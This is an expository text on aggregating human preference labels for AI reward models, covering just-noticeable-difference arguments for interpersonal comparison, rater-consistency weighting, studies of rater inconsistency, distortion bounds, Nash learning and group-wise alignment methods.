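Among raters who are nearly indifferent, pooling weights each person's utilities by their share of the labels and how consistently they choose. A developer could defend weighting by consistency by arguing that people choose more consistently when they care more. On this view, if Ada chooses the religious reply 95% of the time and Ben chooses the secular one 62% of the time, Ada's preference is stronger, and the reward model is right to favour it. Long before reward models existed, economists developed a version of this argument that starts from the smallest difference a person can notice.

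### Noticeable steps

Nineteenth-century psychologists found that people comparing two nearly equal weights often cannot tell which is heavier. The just noticeable difference is the smallest increase that a person detects with a fixed probability, usually 75%.

In 1956 R. Duncan Luce applied the idea to preferences. Nobody can taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so people are indifferent between no grains and one, between one and two, and so on. But most people are not indifferent between no sugar and a spoonful. Luce therefore modeled each person with a utility function u and a threshold δ. The person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ.

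The threshold gives each person's utility scale a natural unit. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten also multiplies his threshold by ten, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. We can call a difference of one threshold a noticeable step.

We can count each person's steps without knowing how Ada's steps compare with Ben's. Francis Edgeworth proposed a way to compare them in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." According to Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Edgeworth regarded this as a first principle that nobody could prove. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a similar proposal as an explicit ethical assumption. They supposed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels among the options, and that moving up one level has the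 same ethical significance for everyone.

### Deriving equal steps from other premises

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, tried to derive Edgeworth's principle from something easier to accept. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each person has a utility function and a threshold of the kind Luce described.
2. Society's ranking has the same form, with a threshold of its own.
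3. If two allocations differ only in what one person receives, society prefers one of them exactly when that person does.

It follows that society ranks allocations by the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold. The proof covers allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps.

If Ada's utility rises by exactly one step while everyone else's stays the same, she is on the edge of noticing the change. By the third premise, society is too, so its utility rises by exactly one of its own steps. The same holds for Ben, so a one-step gain for Ada cancels a one-step loss for Ben, however well off each was to begin with. Repeating this for larger changes gives a ranking by the total number of steps.

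When only one person is affected, the third premise requires society to share that person's preference if they have one, and to be indifferent if they cannot tell the difference. The first requirement is hard to dispute, but the argument depends mostly on the second. Without it, Ben's steps could count double, and society would have a preference about changes of half a step in his utility. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the second requirement by arguing that a difference too small to matter to the only person affected is too small to matter to society.

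The result is meant as a reply to economists who think that choices alone can never support comparisons between people. It would give Robbins's opponents an empirical test of whether an extra pound matters more to the poor than to the rich. For example, a starving person would notice ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one more dollar.

But choices show only how many steps each person gains or loses. The third premise makes one person's step equal to another's, and Argenziano and Gilboa accept that it "does indeed make an implicit comparison of jnd's" (just-noticeable differences). Hammitt (2026), writing about how to weight costs and benefits to different people, concludes that no objective method exists for comparing differences in wellbeing and that analysts must choose weights by judgement. The derivation from noticeable steps does not refute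 this conclusion, because it replaces the judgement about weights with one about how sensitive society should be.

### Ng's argument from majorities

Ng had already derived equal steps from a different premise in 1975. Suppose nobody prefers y to x and at least half the population prefers x to y. Ng's axiom says that x is then better for society, even if the other half is slightly worse off in x without noticing. (He adds a small adjustment for odd numbers of people.)

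If Ada and Ben each gain slightly more than one step while Cleo and Dan each lose slightly less than one, the axiom implies that society gains. If Ada and Ben each gain slightly less than one step while Cleo and Dan each lose slightly more, it implies that society loses. Assuming that social welfare changes smoothly, it must stay the same when Ada and Ben each gain exactly one step and Cleo and Dan each lose one. For the same reason, it stays the same if Ada and Cleo then each gain one step while Ben and Dan each lose one. After both changes, Ben and Cleo are back where they started, Ada has gained two steps and Dan has lost two, so Ada's two steps are worth exactly as much as Dan's.

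Chaining ties in this way might seem doubtful, since the sugar example shows that indifference need not carry over from one comparison to the next. In *An argument for utilitarianism*, Ng and Singer (1990) reply that these ties are exact rather than the result of failing to notice small differences.

Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom relies on counting people, so it comes close to assuming the addition it is meant to prove. They also find something deceptive about taking a cent from someone who will not notice. Ng answers that voting methods rely on counting people too, and that his axiom does not support taking a cent from everyone to enrich one person, because at least half the population must gain noticeably. If only two people are involved, the transfer also counts as an improvement under the sum of utilities that Argenziano and Gilboa derive. Ng regards their result and his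 as the same. The names differ because they divide each person's utility by a threshold and call the sum weighted, while he measures utility in steps from the start and calls it unweighted.

These replies are sound, but the axiom is appealing only if an unnoticed loss is small for everyone. Someone who suspects that Dan's steps are ten times as large as Ada's will deny that her noticeable gain outweighs his unnoticed loss. Both derivations therefore persuade mainly people who already find it plausible that everyone's steps are about the same size.

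### From steps to score gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater chooses their favourite 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, when their expressed strength (their utility difference times their choice consistency) is ln 3, or about 1.10. This threshold is the same for every rater. For a rater with consistency b, one noticeable step is therefore a utility difference of (ln 3)/b. Dividing utilities by the size of a step is the same as multiplying them by b, apart from a constant factor.

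When raters each supply the same share of the labels, pooling applies these weights to small differences. If everyone is nearly indifferent, the pooled score gap is about ln 3 times the average number of steps by which raters prefer one answer to the other. So if Edgeworth was right, pooling in this range adds up utilities in the correct unit.

In the earlier example, Ada and Ben had opposite preferences, each with a utility difference of 1, but Ada's consistency was 3 and Ben's was 0.5. One step is 0.37 on Ada's scale and 2.20 on Ben's, so she prefers the religious reply by 2.7 steps and he prefers the secular one by 0.46. We described the two preferences as equally strong, but Edgeworth would say that Ada's is six times as strong and that we had measured the two utilities in different units. A different threshold, such as 60% or 90%, would change both numbers of steps in the same proportion,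 so the ratio would still be six.

The match fails for stronger preferences because choice probabilities level off near 100%. The last column of the table shows how far a rater moves the pooled win rate from one half, compared with a rater whose preference is one step strong.

| Steps | Expressed strength | Chooses favourite | Influence relative to one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 63.4% | 0.54 |
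| 1 | 1.10 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 90.0% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 96.4% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.49 | 99.6% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 10.99 | 99.998% | 2.00 |

A rater's preference, however strong, counts at most twice as much as a one-step preference. Suppose Ben prefers answer A to answer B by ten steps, while Ada and Cleo each prefer B by one. Counting steps favours A by ten to two. But A's pooled win rate is (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50, so the reward model scores the two answers equally. If one more rater preferred B by one step, B would score higher.

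A developer can recover some of the missing steps by comparing answers that are closer together. Suppose nine answers lie between B and A, evenly spaced for all three raters, and the developer compares only neighbouring answers. Ben prefers the higher answer in each pair by one step, and Ada and Cleo prefer the lower one by a tenth of a step. The pooled win rate for the higher answer is 0.565, which corresponds to a gap of 0.26. The ten gaps add up to 2.62, close to the 2.93 that corresponds to the average number of steps.

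Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also recommend comparing answers with similar scores, because score gaps are hard to estimate when one answer nearly always wins. But a language model does not generate answers with evenly spaced scores, and answers that are evenly spaced for one rater may not be for another.

### Noticing a difference and caring about it

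Edgeworth's principle seems most plausible when the people who notice smaller differences also care more about them. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example of a parking space, a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres, while other drivers may not, so counting noticeable differences favours giving the disabled driver the closer space.

Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the principle looks unfair. A connoisseur and a novice are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the wines and the novice perceives none, so the connoisseur gets the fine bottle. This seems unjust to them because the novice could learn to appreciate wine, perhaps after a chance to drink some. They therefore extend the model to two periods. It can then be worth giving the novice some of the better wine now, even though the connoisseur loses out,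 because the novice will gain more steps from it later.

This reply does not help when a rater's preference is hard to see for reasons other than taste. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is elegantly written, and the other is plain but puts the warning first. An editor who notices small changes of style chooses the elegant answer 96% of the time, a preference of three steps. A hurried rater who takes both medicines is better served by the plain answer, but skims and chooses it only 60% of the time, a preference of 0.37 of a step. Counting steps makes the editor's preference eight times as strong. The pooled model gives the elegant answer a win rate of 0.68 and scores it 0.76 higher. Educating the hurried rater's taste would not help, because they lack time to read.

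Amartya Sen made a related objection to Goodman and Markowitz in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Some people find everything either horrible or magnificent, while others distinguish several grades in between. It seems unfair to treat the first group's move from horrible to magnificent as no more important than the second group's move between neighbouring grades.

Ng can answer the example of the editor because he distinguishes noticeable differences in a thing from noticeable differences in the pleasure or preference it produces. An editor may detect fifty changes of style and be barely happier for any of them. Ng holds that only happiness is valuable in itself, so he wants to count steps of happiness. This defends Edgeworth's principle but not the pooled model, because a label records which answer a rater chose. A developer who counts steps from labels therefore measures how reliably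 people choose, whether or not the better answer would make them noticeably happier.

Steps may also be unequal within one person. Gustav Fechner's law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus assumes that every just noticeable difference is an equal increase in sensation. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether anyone could know this. The step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight need not feel as large as the step from that weight to one that is just noticeably heavier.

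Argenziano and Gilboa's third premise creates a further difficulty specific to pooled models. Ng points out that the premise works only for private goods and for people who care only about what they receive. If Ada's allocation affects Ben, society has a reason to consider him too. A pooled reward model gives every user the same scores, so raising the score of the religious reply changes what both Ada and Ben are likely to receive. Ng repairs the premise by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods, but he accepts that choice data alone are then not enough.

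### Skill, attention or rationality

Machine-learning researchers usually treat consistent choosing as a trait of the annotator, not as a sign of how much the annotator cares. Sun and colleagues call this trait the annotator's ability. In one of their examples, the true quality of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the share of correct labels depends only on the annotator's ability multiplied by the spread in quality. The share is 67% when this product is 1 and 78% when it is 2. A developer can therefore get better labels either by finding better annotators or by giving them answers that vary more in quality.

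The Bradley-Terry formula can also hold even if individual raters never hesitate. Suppose each rater has a personal bias for or against each answer and always makes the same choice, so the randomness comes from which rater the developer asks. A pooled win rate of 75% then doesn't measure anyone's threshold. If three raters in four always choose the religious reply, the score gap is ln 3, or one apparent step, although nobody found the choice difficult. To measure a real step, a developer must ask the same person repeatedly.

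Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use what statisticians call a scale heterogeneity model. All raters share one reward function, but the model multiplies it by a number, called rationality, that depends on the rater's characteristics. Raters whose rationality is zero or less show "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". Because only the product of reward and rationality can be estimated from the labels, the researchers fix part of the rationality function in advance.

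The model was fitted to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. The opening turns of the conversations yielded 42,306 pairs of answers, with the higher-scored answer in each pair counted as the chosen one. Compared with baseline groups, estimated rationality was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models and 0.16 higher for those in the United States. It was only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

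These numbers may reflect something other than rationality. Older raters may have cared more about which answer was better. People in the United States may score higher because the shared reward function happens to fit their tastes, since the model can account for someone with consistently different tastes only by giving them a lower score.

The researchers also tested whether allowing for uncertainty in the fitted rewards helps to select good answers. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and selected answers either by the highest estimated reward or by the highest lower confidence bound on the reward. They used a separate reward model to evaluate the selected answers. Selecting by the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four selection rules and five numbers of candidate answers. This supports caution about uncertain scores, but it does not test whether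 the rationality estimates measure rationality, concern or agreement with the majority.

### Judgements and interests

Scale heterogeneity models increase the influence of consistent raters beyond what pooling gives them. A consistent rater's labels lean more reliably in one direction, and the fit also multiplies each label's pull on the reward by the rater's estimated consistency. If σᵢ is that consistency, wᵢ the label share and Δᵢ the utility difference, the fitted reward gap among nearly indifferent raters is about

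r ≈ (w₁σ₁²Δ₁ + … + wₙσₙ²Δₙ)/(w₁σ₁² + … + wₙσₙ²).

Each person's utilities are now weighted by the square of their consistency. If Ada's consistency is 3 and Ben's is 0.5, and they supply equal numbers of labels, her utilities count 36 times as much as his, compared with six times in an ordinary pooled fit. Suppose their choices on many other prompts have already fixed these consistencies, and they disagree about the grieving user, with utility differences of +1 for Ada and −1 for Ben. The exact solution for this pair is a reward gap of 0.80, close to Ada's +1.

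Giving more consistent raters more weight is right when they are all judging a shared fact. If one thermometer's typical error is a sixth of another's, the best estimate of the temperature gives the more precise thermometer 36 times the weight. The owner of the other thermometer has no reason to object, because everyone wants the true temperature.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* applies this reasoning to tasks with a correct answer that nobody can observe in time, such as judging how hard a delivery route is. It proves that if annotators differ in reliability and all judge the same underlying scores, estimating each annotator's reliability gives strictly more precise scores than ignoring the differences.

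The gains in the paper's experiments are modest. In one test, 624 annotators made 12,728 comparisons of how difficult 490 documents were to read. The ranking from CrowdBT, a Bradley-Terry model that also estimates each annotator's reliability, had a correlation of 0.354 with the true ranking (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1), compared with 0.340 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Three newer methods of the same kind reached between 0.368 and 0.375. CrowdBT's scores were slightly less accurate than the ordinary model's, with a mean squared error of 8.3 against 7.8. The paper says that it combines judgements and does not try to satisfy individual preferences, and it leaves the case of polarised experts to future work.

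Ben's preference for a secular reply is evidence about what would comfort Ben, not a poor measurement of how much Ada would like a religious one. His low consistency makes that evidence less precise, but it doesn't make his comfort less important. A developer who is unsure what Ben wants should ask him more questions rather than give his interests less weight.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a rater would defer to a more careful one. If Ben misjudged an arithmetic answer, he would want the developer to use Ada's label once he saw his mistake. But if Ada prefers a religious reply and Ben doesn't, learning that she chooses more consistently gives him no reason to want that reply.

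Many labels contain information about both accuracy and preference. Whether two medicines interact is a fact, so a pharmacist's labels deserve extra weight on that point, but how prominent the warning should be depends partly on its readers' needs. A developer could collect separate labels for accuracy and preference and apply reliability weights only to the accuracy labels. If each person gives only a single overall choice, the developer has to apply the same consistency estimate to both.

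### What inconsistent raters are doing

Treating inconsistent ratings as a sign of weak preference would be safer if raters who wavered were mostly close to indifferent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to nearly identical material. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 among 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

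In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored exactly the same prompt and answer differently on different occasions. The gaps averaged 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases by apparent cause:

- In 25 cases (57%), the content gave no basis for a stable opinion. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases (32%), the person seemed to form a view on the spot, and different considerations won on different occasions. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
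- In four cases (9%), the person seemed to have misread the task.
- In one case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

The sample is small and contains only inconsistent scores, and the sorting relied on the researchers' reading of the content. Still, it shows that the same amount of noise can have different causes. Giving the greeting scores little weight is reasonable, since the rater hardly cares which greeting the chatbot uses. But the person who scored the role-model answer may have cared about both balance and directness, and someone torn between two strong considerations can choose as inconsistently as someone who doesn't care.

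The PluriHarms data include a more extreme case. Two prompts asked, in different technical language, how to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems. One rater gave the first a harm score of 100 and the second a 0. It is more likely that this person did not understand one of the prompts than that they are nearly indifferent to reactor sabotage.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Edgeworth's argument relies on this case. But they note that a model with random choices does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording and presentation order. Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since they remained among raters who passed attention checks.

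In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Giving less weight to inconsistent raters would therefore make a model stricter about harm as well as more predictable. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

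The same researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun found clear differences by age and location. The datasets differ, and a sample of 42,306 pairs can reveal small effects, but the two studies also measured different things. Ghafouri's team compared each rater's answers with that rater's own earlier answers, while the scale heterogeneity model compares them with a reward function that all raters share. A rater with unusual preferences can therefore be perfectly consistent by the first measure and still look irrational by the second.

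## What pooled comparisons can and cannot say about average welfare

Suppose everyone's utilities are on the same scale and every rater has a choice consistency of 1. There is then a definite answer to which reply gives people the highest average utility, but a developer with unlimited pooled labels can still get it wrong.

### One win rate, two opposite averages

In the version of the earlier example where answer A's win rate was 0.596, if consistency is 1, each of the 60 raters who prefer A gains 5 from getting A instead of B, and each of the 40 who prefer B loses 20. The average difference is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5, so people are better off with B on average.

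In a second population, all 100 raters gain 0.39 from A. Each chooses A with probability s(0.39), which is also 0.596. The average difference is +0.39, so people are better off with A.

The pooled labels look the same in both cases, so the reward model scores A 0.39 higher than B in both, which is right only for the second population.

The cause is that the logistic curve flattens as preferences grow stronger, so the size of the 40 raters' large losses has little effect on the average chance of choosing A. If each rater's chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the utility difference, the average chance would reveal the average difference. Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia used this fact in 2011 in a simpler model, where each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the option's vote share estimates its average utility. Halpern and colleagues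 point out that any curve that is not a straight line causes the same problem as the logistic curve, even with only two answers.

### How much welfare a method can lose

A developer who can't find the best answer may still be able to limit the loss. Researchers who study voting measure this loss with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best answer, while a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

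Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied the idea to AI training in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same consistency, β. They asked how well any method could do with unlimited labels but only one from each rater.

The best possible distortion is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

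which is close to β/2 when β is large. The table gives this value and the range that their bounds imply for a pooled reward model, assuming that training moves all the way to the highest-scoring answer. That answer is the one with the highest Borda score.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion | Pooled reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
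| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because their labels then contain less information about strength of preference. If people always choose the option they prefer, the Borda count's distortion is infinite, and even a randomized method's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. With random Bradley-Terry choices, the bounds depend on β and not on the number of options.

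To see why some loss is unavoidable, let β be 5 and suppose there are 100 answers. One special answer gives 19.9% of people a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. Each of the other 99 gives that minority 0 and everyone else 0.1. The average utility is 0.199 for the special answer and 0.080 for each of the others, so the special answer is 2.48 times as good.

The minority choose the special answer over any other 99.3% of the time, and the majority choose it 37.8% of the time. Its win rate is therefore 0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50. The other answers tie with one another because nobody has a preference between them. Each label is therefore equally likely to favour either answer, whichever of the 100 answers is the special one, so no method can do better than guessing. If we shrink the majority's utility from 0.1 towards zero and rebalance the groups, the ratio approaches 2.53.

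Gölz and colleagues consider this a reasonable guarantee in practice. If people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the best possible distortion is about 2.34. This is a worst-case limit, and the loss in a typical population may be much smaller.

The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. Users have different tasks and tastes, so the top-ranked model may not be the one that helps people most on average. The leaderboard also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and the researchers prove that for some patterns of unequal sampling the gap has no upper limit.

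### When training stays close to the starting model

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model, and this can make the loss much larger. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. We can turn the proof into an example with β = 5 and three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
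| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Suppose that nearly every pair the raters compare includes C, perhaps because the developer took the answers from another model. The scores of A and B then depend on how often each beats C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, because of the minority, and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores B above A. A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any of these.

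This would not matter if the language model learned to write C, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C, so that limited training cannot make C common. Training can then only shift probability from A to B. People end up with an average utility of about 0.03 when they could have had about 0.19, a ratio of 6.5. If β = 10, the majority's utility for A is 0.1, and the minority is 0.02% of people, the ratio is about 500.

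The loss in this example comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the language model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), studied training with reward clipping, which caps the fitted scores before the language model learns from them. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), distortion under this method grows only in proportion to β if the developer draws both answers in every pair independently from the starting model. This guarantee therefore grows at the same rate as the best possible one, though it may be larger by a constant factor.

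The exponential loss is thus much riskier for developers who reuse comparisons of another model's answers than for those who collect new comparisons of their own model's answers and clip the scores.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, attains the best possible distortion exactly. It uses the win rates between pairs of answers directly, without scoring each answer, and looks for a language model whose answers no other model can beat more than half the time.

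The idea comes from a voting method called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible answer. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each and ask which one a random rater would choose. A maximal lottery wins at least half of these comparisons against every other lottery. We can think of it as the best strategy in a game where two players each try to pick the answer a random rater would choose. It follows from John von Neumann's work on such games that a maximal lottery always exists.

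If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. If the majority preferences form a circle, the lottery mixes the answers. In the earlier circle of religious, secular and practical replies, each reply gets a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of the practical reply doesn't help it, because the two copies share its third. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery.

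Developers cannot list all of a large language model's possible answers and solve the game, so they approximate the solution by training the model against earlier versions of itself.

The guarantee follows from two straight lines. With β = 5, a rater's chance of choosing x over y rises at a rate of at most 1.25 per unit of utility, which is the slope of the curve where the rater is indifferent. Averaged over the whole range from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1, the slope is 0.493. When a rater prefers x, the curve lies on or below the steeper line, and when a rater prefers y, it lies on or below the shallower one. For any x and y it follows that

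win rate of x over y − ½ ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y).

The same inequality holds if x and y are lotteries. Let x be the maximal lottery and y the answer with the highest average utility. The maximal lottery wins against y at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The best answer's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times the maximal lottery's.

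The argument still works when training must stay near the starting model, as long as we restrict both players in the game to the same nearby models. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning shifts probability towards A because A usually beats B.

Nash learning has a better worst case than pooling, but pooling does better for some populations. In the earlier example of five raters, the pooled labels favoured the religious reply, although the secular reply won both of its majority contests and is therefore the one Nash learning always gives. If the three raters who prefer the secular reply have utilities of 1 for it and 0.9 for the religious one, and the other two have utilities of 0 and 1, the religious reply averages 0.94 and the secular one 0.60, so pooling does better.

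### What the bounds assume about people

These results assume that people's utilities are already comparable. They bound how much average utility a method can lose once somebody has decided what to average, but they don't justify that decision.

Pooled reward models compare the strength of different people's preferences mainly by assuming a single β. This assumption implies that two people who choose equally reliably between two answers have equally strong preferences, which is close to Edgeworth's proposal to count everyone's noticeable steps equally. If utilities are also limited to the range from 0 to 1, nobody's preference can be stronger than a fixed number of steps, about four and a half when β = 5. People need not use the whole range, so the model doesn't assume that everyone has the same amount at stake.

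If consistency differs between people, the guarantee can fail. Suppose half the raters are careful, with a consistency (β) of 5, and get a utility of 0.1 from answer A and 0 from answer B. The other half are in a hurry, with a consistency of 0.2, and get 0 from A and 1 from B. The careful raters choose A 62% of the time and the hurried ones choose it 45% of the time, so A's overall win rate is 53.6%. Nash learning and a pooled reward model therefore both favour A, although its average utility is 0.05 and B's is 0.5. That is a ratio of 10, which exceeds the bound of 2.53 for β = 5.

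A developer who assumed that everyone had a consistency of 5 could explain the same labels by supposing that the hurried raters gain only 0.04 from B. A would then average 0.05 and B 0.02, so A would be the better answer. The labels fit both accounts, and the mathematics of distortion provides no basis for choosing between them.

A ratio of averages also requires a fixed zero, in addition to a common unit. If two answers have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio is 2. If we add 0.5 to everyone's utilities, the averages become 0.7 and 0.6 and the ratio falls to 1.17, although every gain and loss is the same size as before. A claim that a method achieves 40% of the best average therefore depends on where the zero is, even though the choice of zero doesn't affect which answer has the highest average.

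### Two labels from the same rater

Suppose the developer asks each rater twice about the same pair, and each rater's two choices are independent. In the population with 60 mild supporters of A and 40 strong opponents, 59.2% of raters choose A both times. In the population where everyone gains 0.39 from A, only 0.596², or 35.5%, do. A second label per rater therefore lets the developer distinguish two populations that look the same with one label, because it shows whether the split comes from differences between raters or from variation in each rater's own choices.

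Labels from the same rater on different pairs also help. In the example with 100 answers, someone who chooses the special answer over one alternative probably belongs to the minority that loves it, and so will probably choose it over another. If choices are independent once we know the rater's utilities, 31% of raters would choose the special answer over each of two alternatives. Only 25% would choose a given ordinary answer over each of two other ordinary answers. A developer could therefore find the special answer by checking which choices tend to come from the same raters.

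To use this information, the developer has to record which labels come from the same person. Pooling and Nash learning both discard it because they use only the overall win rate for each pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit on distortion still holds with two or more labels per rater, provided the method rarely picks an answer that loses to every other by majority. The probability of picking such an answer must be at most one divided by the number of answers. This seemingly sensible requirement can prevent a method from favoring the best answer. With a slight change to the proportions, the special answer loses every contest but is still the best on average.

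Halpern and colleagues report stronger results for models in which a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. Raters differ in their weights, and the developer wants to know how common each set of weights is. One comparison per rater is not enough, because raters who are all indifferent produce the same even split as two equal groups with strong and opposite preferences. Under mild conditions on the problem's structure, two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues studied raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and Luise Ge and colleagues studied raters who always choose the answer they prefer. Other researchers obtained a similar result by asking people to pick the best of three answers.

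A developer who knows the distribution can also pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

Without assumptions like these about how utilities are built up, two labels can still leave the average uncertain. If the 40 opponents of A lose 6 each instead of 20, the average difference changes from −5 to +0.6, so A becomes the better answer. But A's win rate rises only from 0.596 to 0.597, and the share who choose it twice stays at 59.2%. People who lose 6 reject A 99.8% of the time, so their choices look almost the same as those of people who lose 20. Telling the two cases apart would take around a million labels on this one pair.

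Nor do extra labels supply a common unit, because they still can't separate how much a rater cares from how consistently that rater chooses.

### From hidden context to separate groups

Before these results, researchers had looked for signs of disagreement in data that did not record who gave each label. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

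The researchers' method, which they called distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores with probabilities instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. In one part of the dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they chose the answer that did not comply with a harmful request. The researchers combined the two parts and trained a reward model on them without indicating which instructions applied to which label.

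A method like this can work because divisive answers produce a distinctive pattern in pooled data. An answer of middling quality usually beats worse answers and loses to better ones, while an answer that half the raters love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against nearly everything. Reproducing the divisive answer's pattern takes a wide range of scores rather than a single score.

The method detected the hidden context and gave uncertain scores where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The researchers also tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. When they penalised answers with uncertain scores, the reward model ranked the jailbroken answer higher much less often. This is good evidence that some signs of disagreement survive pooling. But the hidden context was a choice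 between two sets of instructions, which is simpler than the differences between people's values. Penalising uncertainty also makes the scoring more cautious without estimating average utility.

Later methods preserved more of the disagreement. Some sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that needs neither groups nor raters' identities. It fits a small collection of reward functions so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. If two thirds of raters choose the religious reply, about two thirds of the functions score it higher. The collection reproduces how many raters prefer each answer but not how strongly they prefer it.

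In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the work on distortion to chatbots that know something about the user and can give different groups different answers. They wanted a guarantee for every group at once, including overlapping groups. Training a separate model for each combination of groups would be impractical, since ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery for each group, gives each user a mixture of their groups' lotteries, and updates those lotteries after each label.

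With enough labels, each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, is at most the best possible distortion for the population as a whole. The number of labels needed rises slowly with the number of groups, though small groups need more. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and training can move far enough from the starting model to reach it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

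The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They converted each rating from 1 to 5 into a utility between 0 and 1, simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare on ratings they had held back. The six groups were the whole sample, people aged 45 and over, women, people with children, people who work from home and people who rated their coffee expertise low. A second test used 1,497 sets of artificial ratings, in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen characters and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?". The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst in each run.

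| Method | Coffee ratings | Artificial ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

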